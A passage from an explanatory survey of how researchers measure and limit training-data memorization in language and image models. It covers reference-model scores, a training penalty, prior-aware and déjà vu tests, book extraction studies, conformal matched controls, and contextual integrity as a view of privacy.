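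Memorization also depended on whether the model could learn a general rule. In one version of the task, the model had to give a portal number that an unstated rule derived from six details in the dossier. When the rule was a small lookup table, models learned it and stored almost nothing about individuals. They never learned the harder rules, and under one of these, the larger models memorized the exact numbers of 15–20% of the training applicants after long training.

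Smaller datasets also increased memorization, as did higher learning rates, which make each update change the model more. The learning rate effect held even between models that fitted the training data equally well, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the lowest validation loss.

Early stopping prevents much of the memorization, but it helps least with rare, hard-to-predict spans because validation loss averages over all tokens. Suppose each essay has 1,000 tokens, including a ten-token phone number. If another pass over the data improves the prediction of the 990 ordinary tokens by 0.05 nats each, validation loss will fall even if the phone numbers in the validation essays become 4 nats harder to predict. Training therefore continues, and the model may memorize more of the phone numbers in the training essays with each pass.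 In the essay experiments, memorization was already rising before validation loss reached its minimum.

In an extreme version of the experiment, the researchers took 2,000 applicant examples and made 20 of them ask for the applicant's "favorite number", four random digits that appeared nowhere in the dossier. When they trained models on such examples alone, validation loss reached its minimum after one pass because there was no pattern to learn. Mixed with ordinary examples, the same 20 secrets got about ten passes because the model was still improving at the main task. Measured against the reference, the secrets became 66 times as probable as they did without the ordinary examples for the smallest model, and 15 times as probable for the next size up, although results varied widely between runs. In similar mixtures, the effect disappeared for models with a billion parameters or more, which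 learned the main task in one or two passes. The effect depends on how long the ordinary examples prolong training, so it may matter less for large models that need only a short fine-tuning run.

### Training against the score

The score can also act as a brake during training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first train the reference on one half of the data and freeze it. They then train the target on the other half with an extra cost for every token:

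$$-\log p_{\text{target}} + w \cdot \max\left(0,\; \log p_{\text{target}} - \log p_{\text{ref}} - \epsilon\right)$$

While the target's advantage on a token is below the threshold ε, the model trains on that token as usual. Once the advantage exceeds ε, a weight *w* of 1 stops the model from learning the token any further, and a weight of 2 pushes its probability back down. Nobody has to mark which tokens are sensitive, because the comparison identifies those that can't be predicted well from the other half of the data.

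The threshold ε also limits the probability of a whole span. If each of its *L* tokens stays below the threshold, the target model can give the span at most $e^{L\epsilon}$ times the probability the reference model gives it, which is 1.65 times for a ten-token phone number and a threshold of 0.05. This is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, which limits the influence of every training example through clipping and added noise. The bound holds only for spans that someone has checked, and it is useless if the reference model has also learned the number.

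The table compares the penalty with three existing methods. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and DP-AdamW is a differentially private optimizer. Each cell gives the loss on new data, then the largest separation among the four scores. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Essays, 70 million parameters | Clinical cases, 1 billion | Rare favorite numbers, 160 million |
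|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.48 / 0.62 | 2.07 / 0.84 | 0.0103 / 0.96 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.36 / 0.21 | 3.11 / 0.24 | 0.0070 / 0.51 |
| DP-AdamW | 3.73 / 0.17 | 3.93 / 0.18 | 0.0497 / 0.14 |
| Penalty (*w* = 2, ε = 0.05) | 3.55 / 0.12 | 2.74 / 0.33 | 0.0143 / 0.14 |
| Penalty (*w* = 1, ε = 0) with LoRA | 3.37 / 0.17 | not listed | 0.0084 / 0.14 |
| Separation that could be chance | up to 0.17 | up to 0.26 | up to 0.27 |

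Standard tools against overfitting, such as dropout, hardly reduced memorization. Differential privacy did reduce it, but on the essays it gave up much of the improvement from training, relative to an untrained model's loss of 3.91. On the rare numbers, the penalty reduced separation to chance level and raised the loss only from 0.012 to 0.0143.

The penalty did worse on the clinical cases. It raised the loss from 2.28 with no defence to 2.74, which makes each token of a correct diagnosis about 37% less probable on average, and some separation remained. That drop isn't small for a model whose job is to diagnose. The results were better with an 8-billion-parameter model, where about half the original separation remained and the loss rose by less than 0.1 nats. Both tests used only 20 memorized diagnoses, so small differences in separation mean little.

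Another experiment also suggests that the choice of reference matters. When the researchers used the original pretrained model as the reference for the essays, the target model got worse at its task but still memorized about as much as the undefended model. The penalty suppressed everything the target had learned from fine-tuning. The researchers haven't tested the method against attackers who know about the defence and train their own models to get around it.

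### Doing without a second language model

Splitting the data doesn't help someone who receives a finished model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses the model as its own reference, with different prompts. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may have memorized the sentence, or it may produce "John Doe" in many places because the name is a common placeholder.

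Their test takes a suffix *s* and the prefix *p* that preceded it in the training data. The suffix counts as prior-aware memorized if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

for two chosen thresholds, *m* and *n*. The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix. The second requires the suffix to be much more likely after its own prefix than after others. To estimate *P*(*s*), the researchers draw random prefixes from the training data and average the probability of the suffix after each. If "John Doe" has a probability of 0.2 after the murder sentence and 0.1 on average elsewhere, the ratio is only 2. A name with the same 0.2 after its own prefix and one in a million elsewhere would have a ratio of 200,000.

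Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization on 50 passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they trained another small GPT-2 model without it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is good for a score that needs no training but too low to treat them as interchangeable for a single passage. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, the second condition rejected 55–90% of the sequences that would have counted as memorized under a test of verbatim generation alone.

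Sequences the test rejects aren't necessarily safe. Suppose an employee's phone number appears in the signature of thousands of emails. The model may then produce it after many different prefixes, so the ratio will be low and the number will look like a common phrase, even though nobody could have guessed it without the training data. The test only checks whether a suffix belongs to one prefix, so it can miss private facts the model has learned.

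An auditor who doesn't know which texts were in the training data can generate text with the suspect model and with a model trained for the comparison, then compare the perplexity and average log-probability of the two sets of output. But any difference may come from the models' size or design, and it doesn't identify any record that needs protection.

### Predicting a swan from the water

The same comparison works for images. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers and doesn't generate text that an auditor could check. The déjà vu test therefore passes a piece of background from a training photograph through the encoder and uses the output to predict what was in the foreground. If the output for a patch of water reveals that the photograph showed a black swan, the encoder may have memorized that photograph, or most patches of water in the dataset may appear with black swans.

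The original test separated these explanations by splitting the set of photographs in half and training an encoder on each half, much like Target Reference Advantage. A photograph counted as memorized if the encoder trained on it led to the right answer and the other one didn't. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replaced the second encoder with a simpler model that predicts the foreground directly from the background. They tried an ordinary image classifier and a naive Bayes model, which multiplies probabilities for the objects detected in the background. This made it possible to test encoders that others had already trained on the full dataset.

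The simpler test gave similar totals to the two-encoder test. Both found comparable memorization in the encoders VICReg and Barlow Twins, and much less in DINO. For CLIP, which links images to captions, the two tests put the average excess precision in predicting objects at 0.06 and 0.07. Encoders trained on all of ImageNet memorized less than the same designs trained on 300,000 of its images, which matches the effect of dataset size in text models.

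Memorization scores are less reliable for individual photographs. Different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on which foregrounds were predictable from their backgrounds, so changing the reference model can change which photographs count as memorized. That is acceptable for ranking encoders, but someone whose photograph is in the dataset would want a more reliable way to tell whether it was memorized.

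### Cost and access

Auditors often have to choose a score by what they can afford and what the developer lets them see.

| Score | Additional training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | none | token probabilities |
| Exposure | none | token probabilities and suitable decoys |
| General reference model | none if a suitable public model exists | token probabilities from both models |
| Prior-aware memorization | none | token probabilities and a sample of training prefixes |
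| Target Reference Advantage | two models, each on half the data | training data and training procedure |
| Counterfactual memorization | many models | training data and training procedure |
| Déjà vu with one encoder | one simple classifier per dataset | the encoder's outputs and images with labelled foregrounds |

All the text scores in the table need a candidate text, and none can be computed through a service that returns only finished answers. An outside auditor can usually compute only the first three, which use the crudest references.

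Most developers who fine-tune their own models can use Target Reference Advantage, but a developer who has already trained on all the data must train two new models, each on half of it. The scores then describe those two models, and they will probably overstate how much the released model memorized, because smaller datasets lead to more memorization. When used as a penalty during training, the method adds at most about a third to the compute for the target, plus the compute for the reference.

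### Predicting memorization before it happens

By the time these scores are available, some model has already memorized the text. It would be more useful to find vulnerable records in advance, ideally from the text alone. One possible predictor is compressibility, since repetitive text should be easier to store.

In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 tokens from a training text and counted how many edits it would take to turn the next 50 tokens each model produced into the real continuation. Across 240,000 passages, measures of compressibility had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the number of edits for OLMo-1B. The researchers then pooled all passages that needed the same number of edits and calculated the entropy of each pool, which is low when a few tokens make up most of the text. For the same model, the correlation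 between entropy and the number of edits was 0.97.

The second figure is impressive, but a developer can't use it to decide which records to remove. Sorting passages into pools requires running the trained model on them. Pooling also averages away the differences between individual passages that made the first correlation weak. Part of the trend may come from pool size, because a pool with few passages can't contain many different tokens.

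Measurements from the pretrained model work much better. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a model once on a million sequences and recorded which ones it could then continue exactly for 50 tokens, leaving out those the pretrained model could already reproduce. They trained a classifier to predict which sequences would be memorized from measurements on the pretrained model, including perplexity, how evenly the surprisal was spread, and how far the loss on a sequence fell after a single training step on it. A developer can use the classifier to score new data before fine-tuning on it.

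For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all six datasets, compared with 0.60 to 0.78 for compressibility alone. In new web text, the highest-scoring 1% of sequences included 92–99% of those the models later memorized. In chatbot conversations, the top 1% included only 6.5–9%. Removing the top 10% before fine-tuning eliminated exact memorization of web text, halved it for code, and reduced it from 4.9% to 2.9% for conversations, with little effect on the model's abilities. Removing a random 10% barely reduced memorization.

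The memorized sequences were on average more compressible and less surprising than the others, and they shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical texts, the eight-token phrases in a memorized sequence had a median of 4,700 matches elsewhere in the dataset, compared with 35 for sequences that were equally easy to learn but not memorized. This is evidence against the view that memorization scores find what a model learned from one record.

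Research on classifiers suggests the opposite. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, pause training when the median loss has fallen by 95%. By then the model has learned the simple patterns, so they look for texts whose label still doesn't fit the model's internal representation of them. The finished model tends to memorize these outliers, according to a membership test that used 100 additional models as references.

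The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things as memorization. A model is far more likely to reproduce 50 tokens exactly from a licence notice than from a doctor's free-form note. Training could raise the model's chance of producing a patient code in the middle of that note from one in billions to one in eight, and the passage would still not count as memorized if the model chose a different word two lines later. A score based on a reference would flag the code. Borkar and colleagues' classifier is therefore a good tool against copying long passages, but a developer who removes the sequences it flags may leave the patient codes in.

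Pretraining is harder to forecast than fine-tuning. In June 2026, *Position*, a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, listed forecasting it as an open problem because earlier attempts with smaller or partly trained models had not worked well enough. A few months later, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) made some progress with the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They tracked the average loss on passages that the finished model could reproduce and on passages it couldn't. The two averages separated in the first 1% of training.

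They also found two kinds of memorized passages. Passages that appear many times in the training data have to be relearned, because updates from other texts keep overwriting them. Passages that appear at most five times survive because updates from other texts hardly affect them. This would explain how a model can retain something it has seen only once or twice, which is the case that matters most for private records. The evidence is thin, though, because each group had only 32 passages. The labels were also unreliable, since 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as reproducible didn't come out word for word when Eichin and colleagues ran the same models on their own hardware.

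## The case that only extractable text is at risk

A text can have a high memorization score and still be very unlikely to appear in a model's output. In the job-applicant experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, long training made memorized secrets 112 times as probable as unseen ones. If a model would otherwise have produced an applicant's address once in a trillion attempts, it would now do so about once in nine billion, so the address would be about as safe as before.

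Another view is that risk depends on what a model will output. A phone number stored in a model can't hurt its owner until someone gets it out, so on this view the sensible test is to prompt the model and see whether the number appears. The number of queries this takes also measures an attacker's effort. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Extraction requires memorization, but a model can memorize a text that no one manages to extract.

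### One prompt or many tries

The standard test is discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data, typically 100 tokens long, in half and prompts the model with the first half, the prefix. The model continues it by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the second half, the suffix, token for token. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so one attempt per passage is enough.

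This yes-or-no result can understate or overstate the risk that a model will output memorized text. Suppose a model is almost certain of every token in a suffix except one, where it gives the right word a 45% probability and a synonym 50%. Greedy decoding always picks the synonym, so the test misses the suffix. But deployed models usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and this one would produce the exact suffix in almost half of its answers. If a model instead gives the right token a 75% probability at each of 50 steps, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix, but random sampling would do so only about once in 1.8 million attempts (0.75^50).

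Probabilistic extraction measures the probability, *p*, that one attempt produces the whole suffix. The tester runs the model once over the true text and multiplies the probabilities of each suffix token given everything before it. The negative logarithm of *p* is the suffix's surprisal under the trained model. Many studies assume that the model samples only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so *p* is zero if any suffix token falls outside those 40.

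From *p* the tester can calculate the chance of seeing the text at least once in *n* independent attempts:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance takes 299 attempts. For small probabilities, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by *p*. The patient code from the hospital example, which the trained model produced with a probability of 1 in 8, would take 23 attempts.

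Those 23 attempts would contain the right code about three times, among some 20 wrong ones. The formula doesn't cover telling them apart. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, studied this step with GPT-Neo, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages that each occurred only once in the training data, generated 20 continuations of each prefix, and tried to pick out the true one. The continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability was the true one for up to 50.7% of the passages. More elaborate membership inference scores did only slightly better, and some did worse. The passages come from a benchmark built for extraction contests, so the 50.7% figure isn't typical of ordinary text.

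Al Sahili and colleagues also cite Hayes and co-authors, who found that a text's vulnerability to membership inference doesn't directly track how easily it can be extracted. This supports testing outputs directly, because a developer can't determine from a membership score what a model will reproduce.

### Books in open-weight models

Researchers now test extraction mainly on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as a torrent and went into the training data of several models.

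Earlier studies mostly reported average extraction rates for random passages, which are a poor guide to any particular book. Cooper and colleagues slid a 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time and calculated *p* for the second half of every window. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it has about 27,000 overlapping windows. The small steps matter because nobody outside the developer knows where the training program cut the text into pieces, and a prefix that starts in the wrong place can miss a memorized passage.

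A suffix counted as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a 50-token suffix reaches it only if the model gives the right tokens a probability of about 87% on average. An attacker would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing a suffix with *p* of exactly 0.1%.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest. Models also differed in how likely they were to reproduce a particular passage. LLaMA 1 30B completed one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 35%, and smaller models in the same family were less likely to complete it.

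So an average rate can be low even when a model has memorized an entire book. These results are weaker evidence about private text, because bestsellers are widely quoted on the web and a model may have trained on the same sentences many times, whereas a medical note usually exists in one or two copies. The book results show how much a model can memorize, but a hospital can't use them to determine what its own model has memorized.

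### Text that one prompt misses

A test that uses one prefix and requires an exact copy will miss much of what a model has stored. A single wrong token makes the output fail. Under greedy decoding, that token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so an error on the third token may lead the output away from a passage the model has otherwise memorized well. Testers can reduce this problem by accepting near matches, such as any output that needs at most five token changes to become the original. There are far too many near matches to calculate their total probability, so researchers calculate a lower bound instead.

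The choice of prefix matters too. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, so a chat model may decline to continue a passage that it still stores. In *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, Dang and Mohaisen (2025) tested the Pythia models, which lack that training, by prompting them with the beginnings of famous quotations. The share of quotations completed rose from 67% for the smallest model to 76% for the next size, then fell to 46% for the largest, although larger models usually memorize more.

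Dang and Mohaisen propose counting how many different prefixes lead a model to the same text. They first calculate a score, η, from how confidently and accurately the model completes the text from ever longer beginnings, with extra weight on short ones. The text counts as memorized if a search then finds at least

$$P = \lceil \eta \times |s| \rceil$$

distinct prefixes that produce it exactly, where |*s*| is its length in tokens. A 40-token text with a score of 0.2 needs eight. Prefixes count as distinct only if their meanings are far enough apart. In their experiments, searches for memorized texts consistently succeeded and searches for other texts almost never did.

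The rule has the strange side effect of requiring the least evidence where memorization is most doubtful. A text with a weaker score needs fewer prefixes, so the same 40-token text with a score of 0.02 needs only one.

The idea behind it also conflicts with the prior-aware test described earlier. Tiwari and colleagues discount text that appears after many prefixes as a common phrase, whereas Dang and Mohaisen treat many prefixes as a sign of deep memorization. The employee's phone number that appears in thousands of email signatures would pass the prior-aware test as harmless, but counting prefixes could reveal it. However, a common phrase like "thank you for your patience" also has many prefixes, so counting works only when paired with a check that the text was hard to guess.

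Most of these methods need token probabilities, which companies that offer models only as a service often don't provide. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the model's answers. They use surprisal to find the words in a text that are hardest to predict, hide them, and see whether a closed model such as GPT-4 can restore them. The test identified many texts that the models had memorized.

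Suppose a story says that a lighthouse keeper kept a jar of thimbles on the windowsill, and an outside model gives "thimbles" a surprisal of 14 bits. A model that had never seen the story would guess the word correctly about once in 16,000 attempts. It would guess two such words correctly about once in 270 million attempts, provided neither word helps predict the other. Restoring "windowsill" would be much weaker evidence that the model had seen the story, because that word is easier to guess. Here, unlike in a privacy filter, surprisal is used to find the places where a correct answer would be informative, whether or not the hidden word is sensitive.

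### Matched controls

All these tests share a weakness, because a model can produce a text from its training data without having memorized it. Cooper raises this problem with *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another study of copyrighted books, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. To calculate the figure, the study generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. Cooper objects that a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from any competent writer of English. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may have supplied some of the words, although the study removed five-word overlaps. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

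The usual minimum length for counting text as extracted is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, but this is a rule of thumb. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed length or probability can replace a comparison with text the model has never seen. The paper begins with a deliberately absurd test, which asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 openings of Wikipedia articles from its training data. The model repeated 70.1% of them perfectly, but it also repeated 70.6% of openings from articles written after its training ended. Without the second result, the first could have been reported as a huge extraction rate.

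More reasonable tests can fail in the same way. One published method counts a quotation as memorized if a prompt shorter than the quotation can make the model produce it. With a slightly looser criterion for success, this method counted a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized by Llama 2 13B. It also counted something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but the test result doesn't establish that.

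The remedy is a set of matched controls. The tester collects texts that the model can't have trained on but that resemble the suspect texts in source, format and length, and then puts both through exactly the same procedure. The score is usually the probability *p* from above. A suspect text *s* then receives a conformal *p*-value, which has nothing to do with *p* and depends only on how *s* ranks among *N* controls $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

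$$\hat{p}(s)=\frac{1+|\{i:\text{score}(w_i)\geq \text{score}(s)\}|}{N+1}$$

Suppose four of 5,000 controls score at least as high as *s*. The *p*-value is then 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, so a tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% would call *s* memorized. If a fifth control had scored as high, the *p*-value would exceed 0.1% and the tester would make no claim.

If the model had never seen *s*, and the tester had picked *s* in the same way as the controls, then *s* would be equally likely to land in any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 5,001. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties only make the test stricter. With 5,000 controls, the test can't support a false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%.

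### Ten tokens and fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied this to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the suffix was 10 or 50 tokens long.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
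| Training passages completed by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate, so testing only training passages would have overstated memorization considerably. With 50 tokens, the problem almost disappears. Even the floor of 0.04% is too high, because the only control the model completed turned out to contain older text.

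The last two rows compare probabilities instead of greedy outputs, and they reverse the impression that short suffixes reveal more memorization. Short continuations are often easy to guess, so a 10-token suffix has to be almost certain to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token suffix stands out at a probability of about 1 in 112,000. At that threshold, the 50-token suffixes reveal more than twice as much memorization as the 10-token suffixes, and more than three times as much as greedy decoding finds in the same passages.

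Length is a proxy for surprisal here, but fifty tokens of a numbered list may be easier to guess than one random code. A strict 50-token minimum would exclude nearly everything a thief would want, including passwords, card numbers and the hospital's patient codes. Matched controls handle such secrets better because the tester can compare a real code with invented codes in the same format, much as the exposure metric does with decoys. Even a secret of a few tokens can then stand out.

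### What the test certifies

The guarantee limits the false-positive rate, not the share of false alarms among the flagged texts. If an auditor tests 100,000 emails, and the model has memorized 100 of them and never seen the rest, a false-positive rate of 0.1% still produces about 100 false alarms.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by controlling errors across the whole set of flagged texts. The method calculates conformal *p*-values from texts known to be outside the training data and estimates the share of tested texts that were in it. It uses both to choose a set in which the expected share of mistakes stays below a chosen limit. An auditor who wants a list of leaked records needs this guarantee, while the per-text test suits someone asking about one document.

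The rate of 0.1% is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. The true rate would be higher than 0.1% for 44% of these sets, but at most 0.18% for 95% of all sets.

The test's accuracy depends mostly on how well the controls match the suspect texts. If the controls are harder to predict, the threshold will be too low and the tester will overestimate memorization. Controls that contain training data cause the opposite error. Cooper and colleagues, checking by hand and with AI agents, found that 12 of their 5,000 controls included text from before the cutoff. Removing these 12 raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest level from 0.44% to 3.06%. A publication date after the cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a control is free of training data, because new articles can copy old ones.

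### Memorized but out of reach

The conformal test doesn't apply when someone asks how much of one particular book a model has memorized, because they aren't sampling from a population. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Books3 with a book that the same author published after Llama 3.1's training ended. They scored every window of text in both books, then rounded the newer book's highest score up to the next power of ten and used that as the threshold for the older one.

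First they had to remove quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has memorized well. One such passage could have pushed the threshold close to 1 and left almost nothing above it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with coverage measured as a share of the book's characters.

| Book | Comparison book | Threshold | Memorized | Memorized at a threshold 100,000 times as high |
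|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens means that the model assigns each correct token a probability of about 38% on average. That is well below the 87% the 2025 study of books required, but no passage in the newer book's own prose had a higher average.

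A sceptic could say that the pairs match in style but not in fame. A model that has read hundreds of reviews of *The Da Vinci Code* knows its characters and plot, which could make the book's sentences easier to predict even if the model had never read them. Fame can hardly explain the whole result, since more than half of the book still meets a threshold 100,000 times as high. But it makes the 68.5% figure less certain, and one comparison book isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate.

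An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage at the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores higher than the matched controls and that the model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies word for word, and 18.7% qualifies if up to five token changes are allowed.

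On this view, only those figures matter, and the other 56% of the book is memorized but harmless. The distinction is useful because it stops an auditor from treating a probability of 10⁻²⁰ as a leak. But the limit of 100,000 attempts is only an illustration, and it assumes random sampling, while the amount of text an attacker can extract also depends on the decoding method. A method that tracks the most probable continuations, using about as much computation as 20 random samples, recovered 10.4% of the book exactly. That included 1.8% that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

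### Completing text the model never saw

Extraction counts as evidence because a long, unusual text is very unlikely to appear by chance. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that text is removed from the training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens that the 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

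They then deleted more text with stricter filters. The strictest one removed any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and this eliminated about 31% of the training data. A model trained on the rest still completed about 1% of the sequences.

Many of the sequences survived because they were templates, such as genealogy pages that differ only in the surname. Liu and colleagues searched the data for some randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns that any good model can continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively composed a long text that happened to match a deleted one.

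In another experiment, they tried to produce such completions deliberately. They took short texts too recent for existing models to have seen, including a post about how models split text into tokens, and generated up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. In one version, each token had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. After brief training on the garbled copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. They concluded that a test for overlapping phrases can't determine whether a text was in the training data.

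Cooper and colleagues think this line of work has led people to distrust extraction too much. They mainly argue that a near-duplicate of a training text is, for practical purposes, a training text. A model that completes a genealogy page after seeing thousands of almost identical ones has memorized the template, so these completions aren't counterexamples. They also argue that results from one procedure, run without matched controls, can't discredit calibrated results from another.

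The two sides agree more than this suggests, and Percy Liang is an author of both papers. Liu and colleagues also report that completed text and training text overlap heavily, but they object to how people define "in the training data". On the natural examples, Cooper and colleagues have the better argument, since nobody found a completion without a near-copy or a simple pattern behind it. Their definition works less well for the garbled copies. If half of the tokens are wrong, a copy lies far outside a tolerance of five changes in 50, so the original would count as unseen even though the model plainly learned it from the copies. The Roman numerals are also a problem, because matched controls account for them only if the controls include similar lists. Among ordinary articles, a list of numerals would stand out and could count as memorized.

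A successful extraction shows that private information got into the model, but not which document it came from. A hospital might delete a patient's note and retrain its model, but if a doctor had pasted most of the note into a referral letter that is still in the training data, the new model may still complete the note. Liu and colleagues draw a similar lesson for machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen data. Unlearning methods treat retraining without that data as the ideal to imitate, but even retraining doesn't always stop the model from producing the text.

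### When extraction fails

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The matched test limits false alarms but not misses, so a text that scores below the threshold may still be in the model. The tester may have used the wrong prefix, started the window in an unlucky place or demanded an exact copy, or a chat model may have refused. Cooper notes that further training on other data can bring back text that a chat model had stopped producing, so a result for the current version may not hold for a later one.

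Failure to extract a text limits how likely it is to appear under the exact procedure tested. If 10,000 independent samples from one prompt never contain a certain phone number, the tester can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.03% per attempt. That is reassuring if few people will ever enter the prompt, but if a million people do, the number could still appear about 300 times. The samples don't establish a limit for any other prompt.

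Someone can also learn a secret that the model never produces. Suppose an employer has access to a model's token probabilities and wants to know which of ten illnesses an employee has. The employer can put each illness into the same sentence from the employee's medical record and compare the probabilities, adjusting for how common each illness is. Even if the true sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹², far too low for sampling to find it, it may be a thousand times as probable as each of the other nine. The record would be classified as safe under an extraction test, which is reasonable if the model returns only text, but not if anyone can download its weights.

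## The case that sensitivity depends on context

A medical record can be harmless when a doctor reads it but damaging when the patient's employer does. Surprisal, memorization scores and extraction tests can't distinguish these cases, because the text and the model are the same in both.

A fourth view holds that whether a passage is sensitive depends on who passes the information to whom, and on what terms. Its supporters accept that some passages are rare and that models memorize some of them, but they deny that either fact makes a passage sensitive. If they are right, nobody can determine whether a passage is sensitive from statistics of the text or the model alone.

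### One message in two settings

Most versions of this view draw on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. It describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender passes it on). Each setting, such as a hospital or a workplace, has its own norms about which flows are acceptable.

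Suppose someone sends the message "Maria's biopsy was positive and she starts chemotherapy on Monday."

| Parameter | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | hospital oncologist | receptionist at Maria's medical practice |
| Recipient | Maria's family doctor | Maria's manager |
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | diagnosis and treatment | diagnosis and treatment |
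| Transmission principle | in confidence, for her care | as gossip, without her consent |
| Judgement | appropriate | breach |

An outside language model gives the sentence the same surprisal in both settings. The surprisal might change if the model also read the names of the sender and recipient, but it would then measure how often such messages pass between such people. In an office where gossip is common, the breach would therefore get a low surprisal.

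Changing a single parameter can make sharing the same information objectionable. If the hospital sent the family doctor the same sentence as part of a marketing list it had sold, only the transmission principle would differ, but most patients would object.

Training a model on the message creates another flow, in which everyone who uses the model is a possible recipient. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Crisis Text Line, a helpline that admitted sharing data to help a company train language models for customer service. People who text a counsellor in a crisis don't expect this, so the researchers consider sharing any of the data a violation. Deleting names first would not have changed who received the messages or why.

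### Secrets without a fixed form

A filter needs a description of what to look for, even if it is only "improbable text". Brown and colleagues argue that no description is adequate, because secrets have no fixed form.

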